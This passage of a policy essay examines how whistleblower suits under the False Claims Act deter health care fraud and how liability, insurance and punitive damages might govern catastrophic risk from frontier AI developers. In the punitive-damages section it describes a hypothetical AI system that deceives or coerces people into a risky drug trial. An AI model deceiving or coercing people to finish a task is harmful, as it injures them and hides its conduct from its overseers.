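Interviews with relators are also evidence against deliberate waiting. Hutt and Dolinsky cite a study by Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, who interviewed 26 relators in cases against drug companies. None said the bounty had motivated them to sue. They mentioned their ethical standards, risks to public health, and a belief that suing would protect them from retaliation or legal trouble. People may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they acted for money, and these relators had all decided to sue. But a relator who sues to protect herself has good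 reason to do it quickly.

The best evidence on how insiders respond to financial rewards covers whether they sue but not how soon. Dey and colleagues studied three appeals court decisions that raised the likely rewards in only some parts of the country. Courts in the affected areas received 6.9 percent more suits afterwards, and the share of relators who had first reported internally did not fall. The share of suits that ended in a settlement rose by about 3 percent, so the additional suits do not seem to have been mostly frivolous.

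An insider who never reports a fraud delays its discovery longer than one who waits four years. If bounties persuade many silent insiders to speak and a few others to wait, the government could still learn of frauds sooner on the whole. Depoorter and De Mot identified a real flaw in the incentive, but there is no good evidence that it causes more delay than the bounty prevents.

### What continues while a case is under seal

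Filing a suit does not stop the practice it describes. Helms and Sawyer (2026), two lawyers at a firm that defends health care companies, observe in *Behind the Seal* that relators usually expect the government to end the illegal conduct quickly. Instead, cases can sit under seal for months or years.

Secrecy makes sense because a company that learned of the suit could destroy records or intimidate witnesses. But it also means that the defendant "continues to operate as usual" while the government investigates, as Helms and Sawyer put it in their longer guide. If the defendant keeps overbilling during that time, the government can later recover three times the loss, but it cannot undo the additional injuries if the practice also hurts people.

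Two suits against nursing-home operators show how long a case can stay under seal. The relators alleged that the operators had billed federal programs for care that was grossly substandard or never provided. Hall Render's *A Turning Tide* (2026) reports that one suit was sealed for more than eight years and the other for more than nine, while the government filed nearly 50 requests for more time. The government eventually took over part of the case. If the allegations are true and the operators did not improve in the meantime, some residents may have received poor care for the rest of their lives without learning of the suits.

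The seal also discourages the person best placed to warn others. A court can dismiss a relator's case if she discusses the lawsuit in public. In *ACLU v. Holder* (2011), a federal appeals court pointed out that the seal covers the lawsuit and not the facts behind it, so a relator may still disclose the fraud. But a public warning would alert the company and could ruin the investigation, so a relator who needs the government's help has a strong reason to stay quiet.

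In the model above, if a manager waits four years to file, the chance of irreversible harm is 18 percent. It rises to 26 percent if the practice then continues through a two-year seal. Even if she filed on the first day, the chance would be about 10 percent after two years under seal. Persuading insiders to report sooner would therefore help, but the government would also need to act sooner.

### The arrest of Farid Fata

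Officials can act much faster than this when they want to. Farid Fata, a cancer doctor with a large practice near Detroit, gave chemotherapy to people who did not have cancer and billed Medicare and private insurers for it. In July 2013 Soe Maunglay, another doctor at the practice, saw one of Fata's patients in the hospital, where she was being treated for a broken leg, and realized that she was receiving chemotherapy without having cancer. Maunglay told George Karadsheh, the practice's manager, who reported it to federal authorities. Agents arrested Fata on August 6, 2013, within days of the report.

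Fata pleaded guilty in 2014 to health care fraud and other crimes, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to 45 years in prison. Prosecutors identified 553 patients he had harmed with unnecessary treatment. Karadsheh also brought a qui tam suit, but the government did not have to wait for that suit before arresting Fata. It used its criminal powers to stop the treatment and dealt with the money later.

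Helms and Sawyer say that significant harm to patients, such as unnecessary surgery, forces the Justice Department to move quickly. They are describing investigations the government starts itself, but the point also fits the Fata case. The nursing-home suits also alleged harm to patients, but they stayed under seal for most of a decade. One difference may be that the danger was easier to prove in the Fata case. A doctor can check a patient's records and see that she has no cancer, whereas showing that a chain of nursing homes gave inadequate care may require years of staffing records and medical files.

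A nurse had reported Fata's practice before Karadsheh did. Angela Swantek, who specialized in chemotherapy, visited for a job interview in 2010 and saw staff giving the drugs incorrectly. She left and complained to the Michigan agency that licenses health workers, which told her in 2011 that it had found no violation. Swantek did not know that some of the patients had no cancer, and her complaint went to a licensing agency, while Karadsheh's information went to federal investigators who could make an arrest. Fata kept treating patients for about three years after Swantek complained.

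## How suits over past fraud prevent future fraud

The False Claims Act can prevent fraud even when penalties come years later, because a payment that a company expects to make in five years can change whether it cheats today. This requires companies to think a penalty is likely and large enough.

### How likely a penalty must be

Suppose that the medical supplier's managers are considering an overcharge of $10 million. Let *p* be the chance that the company eventually has to pay for it, *m* the multiple of the loss it would pay, *T* the number of years until it pays, and *r* the yearly rate at which it discounts future costs. For each dollar of harm, the company's expected cost in today's money is *p* × *m* × e^(−*rT*). The expected cost covers the harm when

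*p* × *m* × e^(−*rT*) ≥ 1

With treble damages and no delay, *p* must be at least one third. At a discount rate of 8 percent, a dollar due in five years costs the company 67 cents today. Treble damages paid after five years therefore cost about as much as double damages paid at once, so *p* must be about one half. If the company expects to settle for double damages after five years, *p* must be about three quarters.

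The penalties for each false claim can greatly lower this threshold. The judge in the Janssen case ordered the company to pay more than thirteen times the government's loss. At that multiple, an 11 percent chance of paying would be enough, even with a five-year delay.

Managers would compare the expected cost with their own gain, which may be smaller than the harm. A supplier that sends a false invoice gains every dollar that Medicare loses, but a hospital that performs an unnecessary operation still has to pay for staff and equipment. If the hospital keeps 30 cents of each dollar, the expected cost of treble damages five years later exceeds its gain once *p* passes about 15 percent. Hospitals may therefore give up a wasteful practice even when *p* is too low to stop suppliers from sending false invoices.

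Nobody knows the value of *p*, because nobody can count undetected frauds. Leder-Luis obtained Justice Department records of completed health care suits through 2012, and only 35.7 percent of those suits had recovered any money. Some of the others were presumably groundless, but many frauds never lead to a suit, so *p* could be well under a third for a typical fraud. Leder-Luis and Malani attribute health care fraud partly to expected penalties that are too low.

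A company accused of fraud can lose more than damages, and some losses come sooner. *Whistle-Blowing: Target Firm Characteristics and Economic Consequences*, a study of employees' public allegations of financial misdeeds, found that share prices fell by an average of 2.8 percent relative to the market within five days. The seal delays this reaction in a qui tam case. A hospital that breaks the terms of its settlement can also lose the right to bill Medicare and Medicaid, which could cost it far more than the damages.

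A suit can also raise *p* for others who use the same practice. After one supplier settles, investigators know what to look for, and employees of other suppliers know that reporting the practice can earn them a bounty. False invoices then become riskier, so a company that found the fraud worthwhile last year may stop.

Specific deterrence here means a decline in the practice that a suit attacked, among everyone who engaged in it. For example, the supplier's competitors might stop overcharging for the same equipment. General deterrence is a decline in other kinds of wrongdoing because people fear that they will be caught too, as when a drug maker abandons an unrelated kickback scheme because the suit frightened its managers.

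### What Medicare saved after four groups of suits

The best-known estimate of specific deterrence comes from Leder-Luis, who combined records of qui tam suits with Medicare claims from 1999 to 2016. He sorted 170 potential cases from Justice Department press releases into 54 groups by the kind of fraud alleged. He studied the four largest groups for which he had usable data, each with more than $100 million in settlements. Together, the four groups involved hundreds of defendants and accounted for about 7 percent of all money from health care qui tam settlements.

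To measure deterrence, he estimated what Medicare would have spent without the suits, using a technique called synthetic control. For most of the groups, he combined other kinds of Medicare spending that relators had not challenged into a weighted average that closely tracked the suspect spending before the first suit. The path of this average after the suit was his estimate of what the suspect spending would have been without the suit.

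Fraudulent spending often rises unusually fast, so few other kinds of spending rise the same way at the same time. He therefore also used spending that had risen similarly a few months or years earlier or later, and shifted it in time so that the two rises lined up. He calls this staggered synthetic control. For each month after the first suit, he subtracted actual spending from the estimate, then added up the differences over five years at a discount rate of 10 percent. Where patients moved to a substitute treatment, he subtracted the extra spending on that treatment.

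| Practice that the relators attacked | Settlements | Estimated savings over five years | Savings per dollar of settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflating extra payments for very costly patients | $923 million | $17.46 billion | 18.92 |
| Promoting Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million | −0.07 |
| Keeping patients overnight for a minor spine procedure | $214 million | $281 million | 1.31 |
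| Admitting emergency patients unnecessarily | $172 million | $1.22 billion | 7.09 |
| All four groups | $1.91 billion | $18.9 billion | 9.9 |

The four ratios average 6.8, but the ratio of the totals is about 10 because it gives more weight to groups with larger settlements. The extra payments for costly patients account for nearly half of the settlements and 92 percent of the savings, so they pull the ratio of the totals up. The other three groups saved about $1.46 billion on $987 million in settlements, or roughly $1.50 for each settlement dollar.

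A large settlement can have no deterrent effect, as the Botox case shows. Relators alleged that Allergan, the drug's maker, had promoted it for headaches, a use regulators had not approved, and had told doctors to disguise the reason for the injections. Allergan settled for $600 million in August 2010. About two months later, the Food and Drug Administration approved Botox for migraines, so doctors could lawfully continue much of what the relators had called fraud.

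In the spine cases, hospitals had been keeping patients overnight because Medicare paid $6,000 to $11,000 for a short stay and only $500 to $2,000 for the same procedure without one. The suits deterred this practice, and spending on the short stays fell by $539 million relative to the estimate, but a $258 million rise in spending on outpatient spine procedures offset part of the savings.

### How much of the fall to credit to the Tenet suit

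One group supplies nearly all of the savings, so the overall estimate depends mainly on what happened to the extra payments. Medicare pays hospitals a fixed amount for each diagnosis, which gives them a reason to keep costs down but also to avoid very expensive patients. To keep hospitals from avoiding these patients, Medicare adds "outlier payments" when a patient's costs pass a threshold. The threshold formula used a hospital's own past charges, so a hospital could collect more by manipulating its charges.

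On November 4, 2002, a relator sued Tenet Healthcare, a large hospital company, for manipulating Medicare's outlier payments. Tenet settled in June 2006 for $788 million without admitting guilt. At the time of the suit, Medicare was paying hospitals a total of about $500 million a month in outlier payments, which then fell by more than half. A drop of more than $250 million a month adds up to more than Tenet's whole settlement within four months. Tenet alone could not have accounted for the whole drop, so Leder-Luis concludes that the manipulation was widespread and that other hospitals stopped too.

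But the suit may not have caused the whole fall in payments. Leder-Luis describes the formula as the one in use before 2004, which suggests that Medicare changed it early in the five years he measured. If the new formula was harder to manipulate, payments would have fallen without any suit. His comparison categories, such as hospice care and medical equipment, had different payment rules, so his estimate of the suit's effect would include the effect of the new formula.

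The timing also makes it hard to know why other hospitals' payments fell. He counts savings from the day the relator sued, but a qui tam complaint is secret at that point, so other hospitals would not normally have known about it. Any immediate fall in their payments must have had another cause, such as news that officials were looking into outlier payments. An investigation that a relator started could still have caused part of the fall.

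He tested his estimate by changing its assumptions. If he assumed that spending would have stayed flat after the suits, the total savings fell to $5.56 billion. If he extended the earlier upward trends in a straight line, he got $13.7 billion, and when he adjusted for shocks that hit all kinds of spending in the same month, he got $27.6 billion. Even the lowest figure is almost three times the settlements. But none of these checks would remove the effect of a rule that applied only to outlier payments.

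He also applied the method to the comparison categories, where no suit had occurred, to see how often it would show a large saving by chance. Outlier payments showed a larger saving than any of them. But he names only five comparison categories for outlier payments, which would therefore rank first one time in six by chance alone. The evidence for emergency admissions is stronger on this test, because each of the five largest defendants showed a larger saving than at least 93 of 100 comparison groups of hospitals.

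*Privatizing Law Enforcement*, an economist's post on the blog Marginal Revolution, raises the separate concern that shifting the comparison categories in time gives the researcher one more thing to adjust when fitting the estimate to the data. The economist still accepts the conclusion because the gains are so large compared with the costs. Leder-Luis estimates that federal agencies and courts spent less than $108.5 million on all the health care qui tam suits filed in 2018.

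### What the estimate leaves out

Leder-Luis chose large suits that had succeeded, so his ratios do not apply to a typical suit, which recovers nothing. He also estimated what those suits added when companies already knew that an insider could sue them, and did not compare this with a situation in which there was no False Claims Act. If the Act's existence had already discouraged many frauds, his figures would not include those savings. They also exclude any savings after the fifth year and the money that honest providers spend to prove their compliance.

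Relators earn nothing for the fraud their suits prevent. A 20 percent share of the outlier settlements would be about $185 million, or around 1 percent of the savings he attributes to those suits.

He suggests that the government could also pay relators a share of the later savings. This would reward an insider for stopping a fraud early, since an earlier suit prevents more fraud. But officials would have to decide how much fraud would have occurred without her suit. His own estimates range from $5.56 billion to $27.6 billion depending on the assumptions, so relators and officials would have a lot to dispute.

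### Fewer unnecessary defibrillators

Some of the practices that relators sue over can injure people, so stopping them can prevent physical harm as well as financial loss. An implantable defibrillator shocks the heart back into a normal rhythm. In 2005 Medicare said it would not pay for preventive implants within 40 days of a heart attack or 90 days of a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, because trials had found no survival benefit. Hospitals kept billing for these implants, and Medicare kept paying.

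Leatrice Ford Richards, a cardiac nurse who advised hospitals on billing, noticed the practice in patients' records. She raised it with administrators, who declined to act. In 2008 she and another consultant filed a qui tam suit. The Justice Department began requesting hospitals' records in March 2010. Between 2013 and 2016 it settled with nearly 500 hospitals for $280 million, and the two relators received $41.8 million of that.

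Howard and McCarthy (2020), in *Deterrence Effects of Antifraud and Abuse Enforcement in Health Care*, used records of all such procedures in Florida to measure the investigation's effect. The investigation could have frightened any hospital, so with no unaffected hospitals for comparison, they compared implants that broke Medicare's rules with implants that followed them. They estimate that the investigation reduced the prohibited implants by 22 percent and would save $2.7 billion nationally over ten years, almost ten times the settlements. They note that the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, assumes savings of only $1.50 for each dollar spent on fighting health care fraud because it counts recoveries and leaves out deterrence.

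The number of implants dropped soon after the investigation became public in 2010, about three years before the first settlements. Hospitals were therefore responding to an expected penalty, as the deterrence argument predicts. Each implant avoided spared a patient an invasive procedure and the risk of infection and needless shocks.

Some hospitals only postponed implants. In Florida, implants between 1 and 90 days after an artery-opening procedure fell from 307 a year to 159, while those between 91 and 180 days rose from 178 to 240. Howard and McCarthy allowed for these postponed implants in their estimate. They also note that implants after heart attacks had begun to fall in mid-2009, before the investigation was public and shortly after doctors presented a new trial's results at a cardiology meeting.

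A national study of a defibrillator registry found a similar decline between 2007 and 2015. Healio's *Use of ICDs not meeting Medicare criteria declined after DOJ investigation* (2018) reports that the decline was substantially larger at hospitals that settled, which suggests that the investigation had an effect. But according to ECRI's *Study Finds DOJ Probe into Implantable Defibrillators Correlates with Decrease* (2018), the decline also appeared among patients whom the investigation did not target. Doctors may have changed their habits for all patients out of caution, or new medical evidence may have changed their minds. Gene Emery of Reuters Health quoted Jeptha Curtis, the study's senior author, as saying that "there are too many factors" to know how many unnecessary implants the investigation prevented.

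Howard and Leder-Luis (2026), in *Reducing Waste through Anti-Fraud Enforcement*, studied suits against hospitals that allegedly admitted too many emergency patients. They found that admission rates fell by 3.6 percentage points without an increase in deaths, and they estimate that Medicare saved $1.3 billion over five years. The finding on deaths matters because hospitals often complain that suits over unnecessary care second-guess doctors' judgment, and fear of being sued could lead a hospital to turn away people who need treatment.

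*Fighting Health Care Fraud*, a talk to health officials (Leder-Luis 2026), adds that the suits involved 205 hospitals and recovered $476 million. The savings were therefore about 2.7 times the recoveries, compared with 7.1 times in Leder-Luis's earlier study of the same practice. The two studies cover different hospitals and use different methods, but the gap is still a good reason not to apply any one of these ratios to a new case.

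### Ambulance companies that kept billing

The clearest contrary evidence comes from ambulance rides for people with kidney failure, who typically travel to a clinic for dialysis three times a week. Medicare pays for an ambulance only if the patient cannot travel safely any other way. Many companies gave rides to people who could have taken a car, and some paid patients to ride. Medicare spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million of these non-emergency rides between 2003 and 2017.

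In *Ambulance Taxis*, Eliason, League and colleagues (2022) compared districts and states where prosecutors brought cases and Medicare introduced new rules at different times. They identified 43 criminal and 26 civil cases over ambulance rides. The civil cases had no statistically detectable effect, according to the Marriner S. Eccles Institute's *Regulate before or litigate after*, while criminal cases reduced monthly rides by 24 percent and billing by 19 percent. With only 26 civil cases, a small effect could have gone undetected, but there is no sign of the large savings found among hospitals.

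The deterrence condition helps explain why. Leder-Luis, who worked on the study, says the government prosecuted only about 100 of more than 3,000 ambulance firms. If a firm thought it had a 3 percent chance of paying treble damages, its expected cost was only about 10 cents for each dollar of fraud, even without delay. Damages would have had to be about thirty times the loss to raise that expected cost to a full dollar. Many of the firms also owned little more than an ambulance, so they could not have paid even treble damages. Some closed after a case and reopened under relatives' names.

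In 2014, Medicare began requiring ambulance companies in some states to show that a patient needed regular rides before it would pay for them. Rides fell by 68 percent immediately and stayed down, and Eliason and colleagues found no evidence that patients' health suffered. They estimate that Medicare would have saved $4.8 billion if it had introduced the requirement in 2003. The requirement applied to every firm in those states, and Medicare had no money to recover for rides that didn't meet it, because it had never paid for them.

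Leder-Luis concludes that civil suits work against large firms, such as hospitals, and that regulation works better against many small ones. A hospital has buildings and a legitimate business to protect, so its managers cannot simply close it after a settlement. This explanation fits both sets of results, though hospitals and ambulance firms also differ in other ways, including how many employees could report a fraud.

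### Effects beyond the practice in the suit

General deterrence is harder to measure because researchers would have to find frauds that people considered and then abandoned. Leder-Luis assumes in his model that the effect is positive but does not estimate it. The assumption is plausible, although a company could respond to a suit by switching to a scheme that insiders are less likely to notice.

Studies provide some evidence that accused companies' behavior improves more broadly. Leder-Luis cites Heese (2018), who found that hospitals prosecuted under the Act became less likely to overbill on broad measures. *Should We Do More* (2019), a review of research on the Act, describes a study by Forlines and Yelowitz that linked whistleblowers' suits to lower Medicaid spending on prescription drugs, including drugs prescribed for unapproved uses.

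There is similar evidence from financial reporting. Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* compared companies facing whistleblower allegations with similar companies that faced none. According to POGO's *Whistleblowing linked to decrease in financial misconduct*, Wilde used 317 public companies whose employees had complained to the Labor Department of retaliation between 2003 and 2010. The accused companies' misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance both fell significantly, and the effect lasted at least two years beyond the year of the allegation.

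Wilde's explanation, in Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference*, is that managers learn from a complaint that regulators may soon look at them more closely. But the complaints in his sample sought protection from retaliation, so his results concern the effect of speaking up, not of a bounty. The sample also leaves out whistleblowers who never complained of retaliation. And a company whose accounts were unusually aggressive in one year might have become more cautious anyway. Comparing it with other companies rules this out only if their accounting was following the same trend.

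All of these studies follow companies that someone had already accused, so they do not show how many companies stay honest because an employee might sue. That deterrence could be the Act's largest effect or a small one.

### What the evidence covers

In the cases where suits appear to have prevented the most fraud, hospitals repeated the same profitable practice thousands of times. This repetition lets researchers compare spending before and after a suit. It also leaves future fraud for the suit to prevent, since a hospital that has sent a thousand false bills can still decide not to send the next thousand. Managers controlled the practice and could stop it without first solving a technical problem. The hospitals could pay a settlement, and their managers expected them to stay in business.

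Ambulance firms repeated their fraud just as often, but few of them faced a suit and many had little to lose. Civil suits had no measurable effect on them.

None of these studies covers a hazard that causes a single disaster. If a dam collapses only once, the managers who neglected it had no earlier collapses from which to learn how likely a penalty was. Only the fear of a penalty could prompt managers to repair the dam in time, and savings on hospital bills are poor evidence of how strong that fear would be.

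## Why the threat of payment weakens when harm cannot be repaired

The threat of having to pay can prevent deaths, even though no payment can restore a life. Suppose a trucking company's worn brakes cause one death a year, and a court orders the company to pay each victim's family $5 million. If new brakes cost $2 million a year, the company will buy them to save money.

So a harm can be impossible to repair and still be easy to deter. The trucking company responds to the threat because it knows the risk, can afford the payments and expects a lawsuit after each death. A company that could cause a catastrophe may not meet all of these conditions. The threat then weakens for that reason, not because money cannot make up for the harm.

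### Lawsuits after harm and rules before it

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares two ways of controlling dangerous activities. Under liability, whoever causes harm pays for it afterwards, while safety regulation relies on officials to set requirements that companies must meet before any harm occurs.

Shavell's choice between liability and regulation depends on four considerations. Liability has the advantage if a company understands the risks of its machines better than officials do, because it lets the company choose its own precautions. Regulation has the advantage if the company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or if the company might escape a lawsuit, perhaps because an illness takes decades to appear and nobody can trace its cause. The fourth consideration, administrative cost, tends to favor liability because courts get involved only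 after harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful companies along with careless ones.

These considerations conflict for a frontier developer whose model could cause a catastrophe. Its engineers probably know more about the model than any official does, which favors liability. But the company might be unable to pay for the harm, and its victims might be unable to sue, which favors regulation. An insider's report can ease the conflict by giving officials some of the engineers' knowledge.

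*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk properly by itself, because companies may avoid paying for the harm they cause and regulators know too little. Using both generally works better.

### When the harm exceeds what the company owns

A party is judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the damages it could owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. The threat of a $100,000 judgment deters this person no more than the threat of a $30,000 one, since either would take everything.

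Large companies have the same problem if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company cannot pay more than it is worth, so its expected payment is at most $1 billion. A precaution that removed the whole risk for $3 billion would leave society $7 billion better off on average but the company's owners $2 billion worse off. Liability alone therefore gives them no reason to take it.

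Let *p* be the chance of the disaster, *L* the harm and *A* the company's assets. Removing the risk is worth up to *pL* to society. If *A* is smaller than *L*, removing it is worth only *pA* to the company. In the example, liability would not lead the company to remove the risk if doing so costs between $1 billion and $10 billion.

Raising damages adds no deterrence when a company already cannot pay them in full. The False Claims Act deters fraud partly by making defendants pay a multiple of the government's loss, but trebling a $1 trillion judgment would not change what a company worth $100 billion expects to pay. The company's victims would receive at most 10 cents for each dollar of harm, and any bounty taken from the recovery would leave them with less.

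The problem also affects which activities a company takes on. In another of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility would never have to pay most of them. It may also spend too little on the plant's safety.

Shavell shows that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose another precaution would cost the developer $800 million and halve its risk. Under strict liability, which makes a company pay however careful it was, the precaution would cut the expected payment from $1 billion to $500 million, so the developer would not take it. Under a negligence rule, if courts regard the precaution as reasonable care, taking it frees the developer from liability and saves the full $1 billion, which is more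 than the precaution costs.

But courts have to decide what reasonable care is, and in practice they compare a company with the best practices in its industry (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). If no developer takes a precaution, a court may not blame any of them for leaving it out.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doubts that a lack of assets is the main problem for AI developers. He estimates that commercial insurers would cover at most $20 billion for one company, and concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that amount but many startups could not. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share matters more, because research on rare catastrophes gives a developer little advantage over its competitors.

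A high valuation does not guarantee that a company could pay. Trout put OpenAI's value at $300 billion in March 2025, but much of a company's market value reflects the profits investors expect, and a disaster could destroy those profits just as the victims sued. A company that could pay $20 billion may also be unable to pay $1 trillion.

### Mistakes, single disasters and missing courts

Liability also deters less when a company underestimates the risk. If the developer's managers believe the chance of disaster is 0.01 percent when it is really 1 percent, they expect to pay only $10 million on average. A larger penalty will not correct their estimate, even if they are honest and fear for their own lives. Shavell suggests criminal penalties for people with too few assets to fear a lawsuit, but the threat of prison does little to deter managers who sincerely believe their product is safe.

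Trout expects overconfidence in a young industry with many startups, and competition can worsen its effects. If ten developers could each release a similar model and only the most confident does, the public faces a risk that the other nine considered too high. A credible warning could help where a penalty would not, because it could change what the managers believe or give officials a reason to overrule them.

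A disaster that happens only once also leaves no ongoing practice to correct, and before it happens nobody has past losses to estimate the risk from. Trout finds virtually no case law or loss data on catastrophes caused by AI. If other companies survived the first one, a suit over it might still deter them.

In the worst cases, nobody may be left to sue. A lawsuit requires surviving victims, a working court and a defendant whose assets still have value. Human extinction would remove all of these, and a lesser catastrophe could remove some. A public compensation fund would not solve this problem because, as Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, governments are judgment-proof against such risks too.

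### Charging for a catastrophe after a smaller accident

A court cannot collect enough after a catastrophe, but it could try to collect earlier. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes doing this through punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. If an AI system caused a smaller accident that revealed a catastrophic risk, the developer would compensate the victims and also pay for the risk.

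Weil illustrates the idea in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* with an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into taking part, and some participants become ill. They can sue for their injuries, but the accident also shows that the developer released a system it could not trust. If releasing it created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would also owe one millionth of the damages for extinction. If a court valued 8 billion lives at $10 million each, the developer would owe $80 billion for that risk.

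Weil gives a formula for dividing this sum among the plaintiffs. In slightly simplified notation, each plaintiff's punitive damages are

*S* = *N* × (*c*/*C*) × (*e*/*E*)

Here *N* is the expected harm that would be too large to collect. The plaintiff's own compensation is *c*, and *C* is all the compensable harm the system was expected to cause. The last fraction depends on how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the risk of this injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, *e* is 1. If they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10 percent, *e* is 0.2. *E* is the average of *e* across all the compensable harm.

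Suppose half of the compensable harm comes from deceiving patients, with an *e* of 1, and half from billing errors, with an *e* of 0.2. The average is 0.6, so the deceived patients would receive five sixths of the punitive damages. Fixing only the billing errors would do little about the catastrophic risk, and the formula is meant to keep a developer from saving much money that way.

In the earlier example, $9 billion of the $10 billion in expected harm would go unpaid. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a smaller accident reveals the danger first and the developer withdraws the system. Punitive damages of $90 billion after that accident would make up the unpaid $9 billion on average, and the developer could barely afford them. If the smaller accident were less likely, the damages would have to be larger, and the developer could not pay them in full. The table leaves out ordinary compensation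 for the smaller accident.

| Chance of a smaller accident first | Punitive damages needed | Most the developer could pay | Expected payment, including the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 billion | $90 billion | $10 billion |
| 5% | $180 billion | $100 billion | $6 billion |
| 1% | $900 billion | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| 0% | None possible | None | $1 billion |

If the $3 billion precaution would prevent both the smaller accident and the catastrophe, the developer gains by taking it when the chance of the smaller accident is above 2 percent. Below that, Weil's proposal is not enough to change the developer's decision.

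Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that his proposal would not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to be preceded by smaller accidents. He also concedes that developers might move to countries with weaker laws, and that lawsuits have little influence on governments that use AI themselves.

Trout raises other objections. Courts have never used punitive damages this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Accidents that reveal a catastrophic risk may be hard to identify, and courts' estimates of that risk would vary widely. Developers might then see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research.

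Weil suggests that juries could estimate the risk with help from experts who test what a model can do and how likely it is to do it. The estimate would reflect what a reasonable developer should have foreseen before releasing the model, and juries would not raise it because an accident later occurred. He defends the approach further in a reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who would use tort law, the law of suits over injuries, mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives it the leading role. In a passage published by LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil argues that any program to reduce AI risk must assume some estimate of that risk. This is true, but a regulator can require a safety test without putting a dollar value on human extinction, while a jury using Weil's formula would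 need one.

A developer might also prevent the revealing accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil acknowledges this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and says the formula must therefore give heavy weight to how closely the accidents are related to that risk. A developer could also hide an accident. Without an insider to tell them, the patients in the clinical trial may never learn that an AI system deceived them, and so might not sue. Weil's proposal may therefore depend on disclosure more than the formula suggests.

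### Making developers buy insurance

Weil would combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance. The required coverage would increase with a model's potentially dangerous abilities, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's notice for one of his talks. His framework also includes strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite, for which people must pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable precautions.

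A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If the person in Shavell's example, who has $30,000, bought insurance against the full $100,000 of harm, 70 percent of the premium would cover losses he would never have to pay. Someone who strongly dislikes risk might still buy the policy, but a company that cares only about its average profit would not.

If the law requires full coverage, the insurer has to charge for the whole risk. The developer in the example would pay a premium of about $10 billion. If the insurer dropped the premium once the $3 billion precaution had removed the risk, the developer would save about $7 billion after paying for the precaution.

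Requiring liability insurance encourages a precaution only if the insurer can observe it. Shavell describes a utility worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of coverage for a nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, better training does not lower the premium. The utility also no longer risks losing its own $200 million, so the insurance could make it less careful. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers requiring companies to own a minimum amount of assets instead, but this could shut out some that ought to be allowed to operate.

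American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear power plants, shows how an insurer can check a company's precautions. According to Trout, it employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects plants and bases its premiums partly on what it finds. He also cites studies of environmental damage, which found that companies take less care when they cannot pay for all the harm, and that compulsory insurance can help.

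For AI, Trout recommends requiring only the few most advanced developers to insure, and only against catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of coverage, without the usual exclusions for nuclear harm or failures of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use insurers they own individually, since these would do little to restrain their owners. Trout expects outside insurers to refuse coverage much above $500 million, so he suggests that the government encourage developers to form a jointly owned insurer and that it threaten to force existing insurers to provide coverage.

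Even the largest commercial policy would leave most of the example's risk uncovered. With $20 billion of insurance on top of the developer's $100 billion, victims could collect $120 billion. The expected payment would rise from $1 billion to $1.2 billion, still well below the precaution's $3 billion cost. An insurer could refuse coverage until the developer took the precaution, but the insurer's expected loss would be only $200 million.

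A government could insure the rest. Under Trout's 2024 proposal, it would charge developers a fee for each training run, based on a survey that rewards experts for honest and careful estimates of the risk. A developer could lower its fee by making its model safer. The fees that the government charged nuclear plants, by contrast, depended on how much power the plants could produce, so safer operation did not reduce them.

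*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation can leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. Trout responds that governments cannot credibly promise to withhold help after a major disaster, so the public already bears much of the risk without charging for it. A fee would improve on that if the experts judged the risk well, but if they judged it too low, the government would undercharge for coverage.

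An article in Lawfare proposes "shared residual liability", under which other frontier developers would help pay what the responsible one could not. With ten developers worth $100 billion each, victims of the $1 trillion disaster could in principle collect the full amount. The responsible developer would still expect to pay only $1 billion, but the other nine would together expect to pay $9 billion, which would give them a strong reason to watch it. To do so, they would need to know what was happening inside a competitor.

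More liability can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) argues that strict liability for AI companies could leave potential victims worse off once the higher cost of insurance is counted. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), which draws lessons from nuclear power, supports compulsory insurance but says that it cannot fully replace regulation.

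### Acting while the choice is still open

Regulators can act before a disaster, but often without knowing whether the danger is real. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, explain why it can make sense to hold back from an irreversible step under such uncertainty. They consider whether to develop a wilderness whose value people might understand better later. People who preserve it now can still choose to develop it later, but they cannot restore it once it has been developed.

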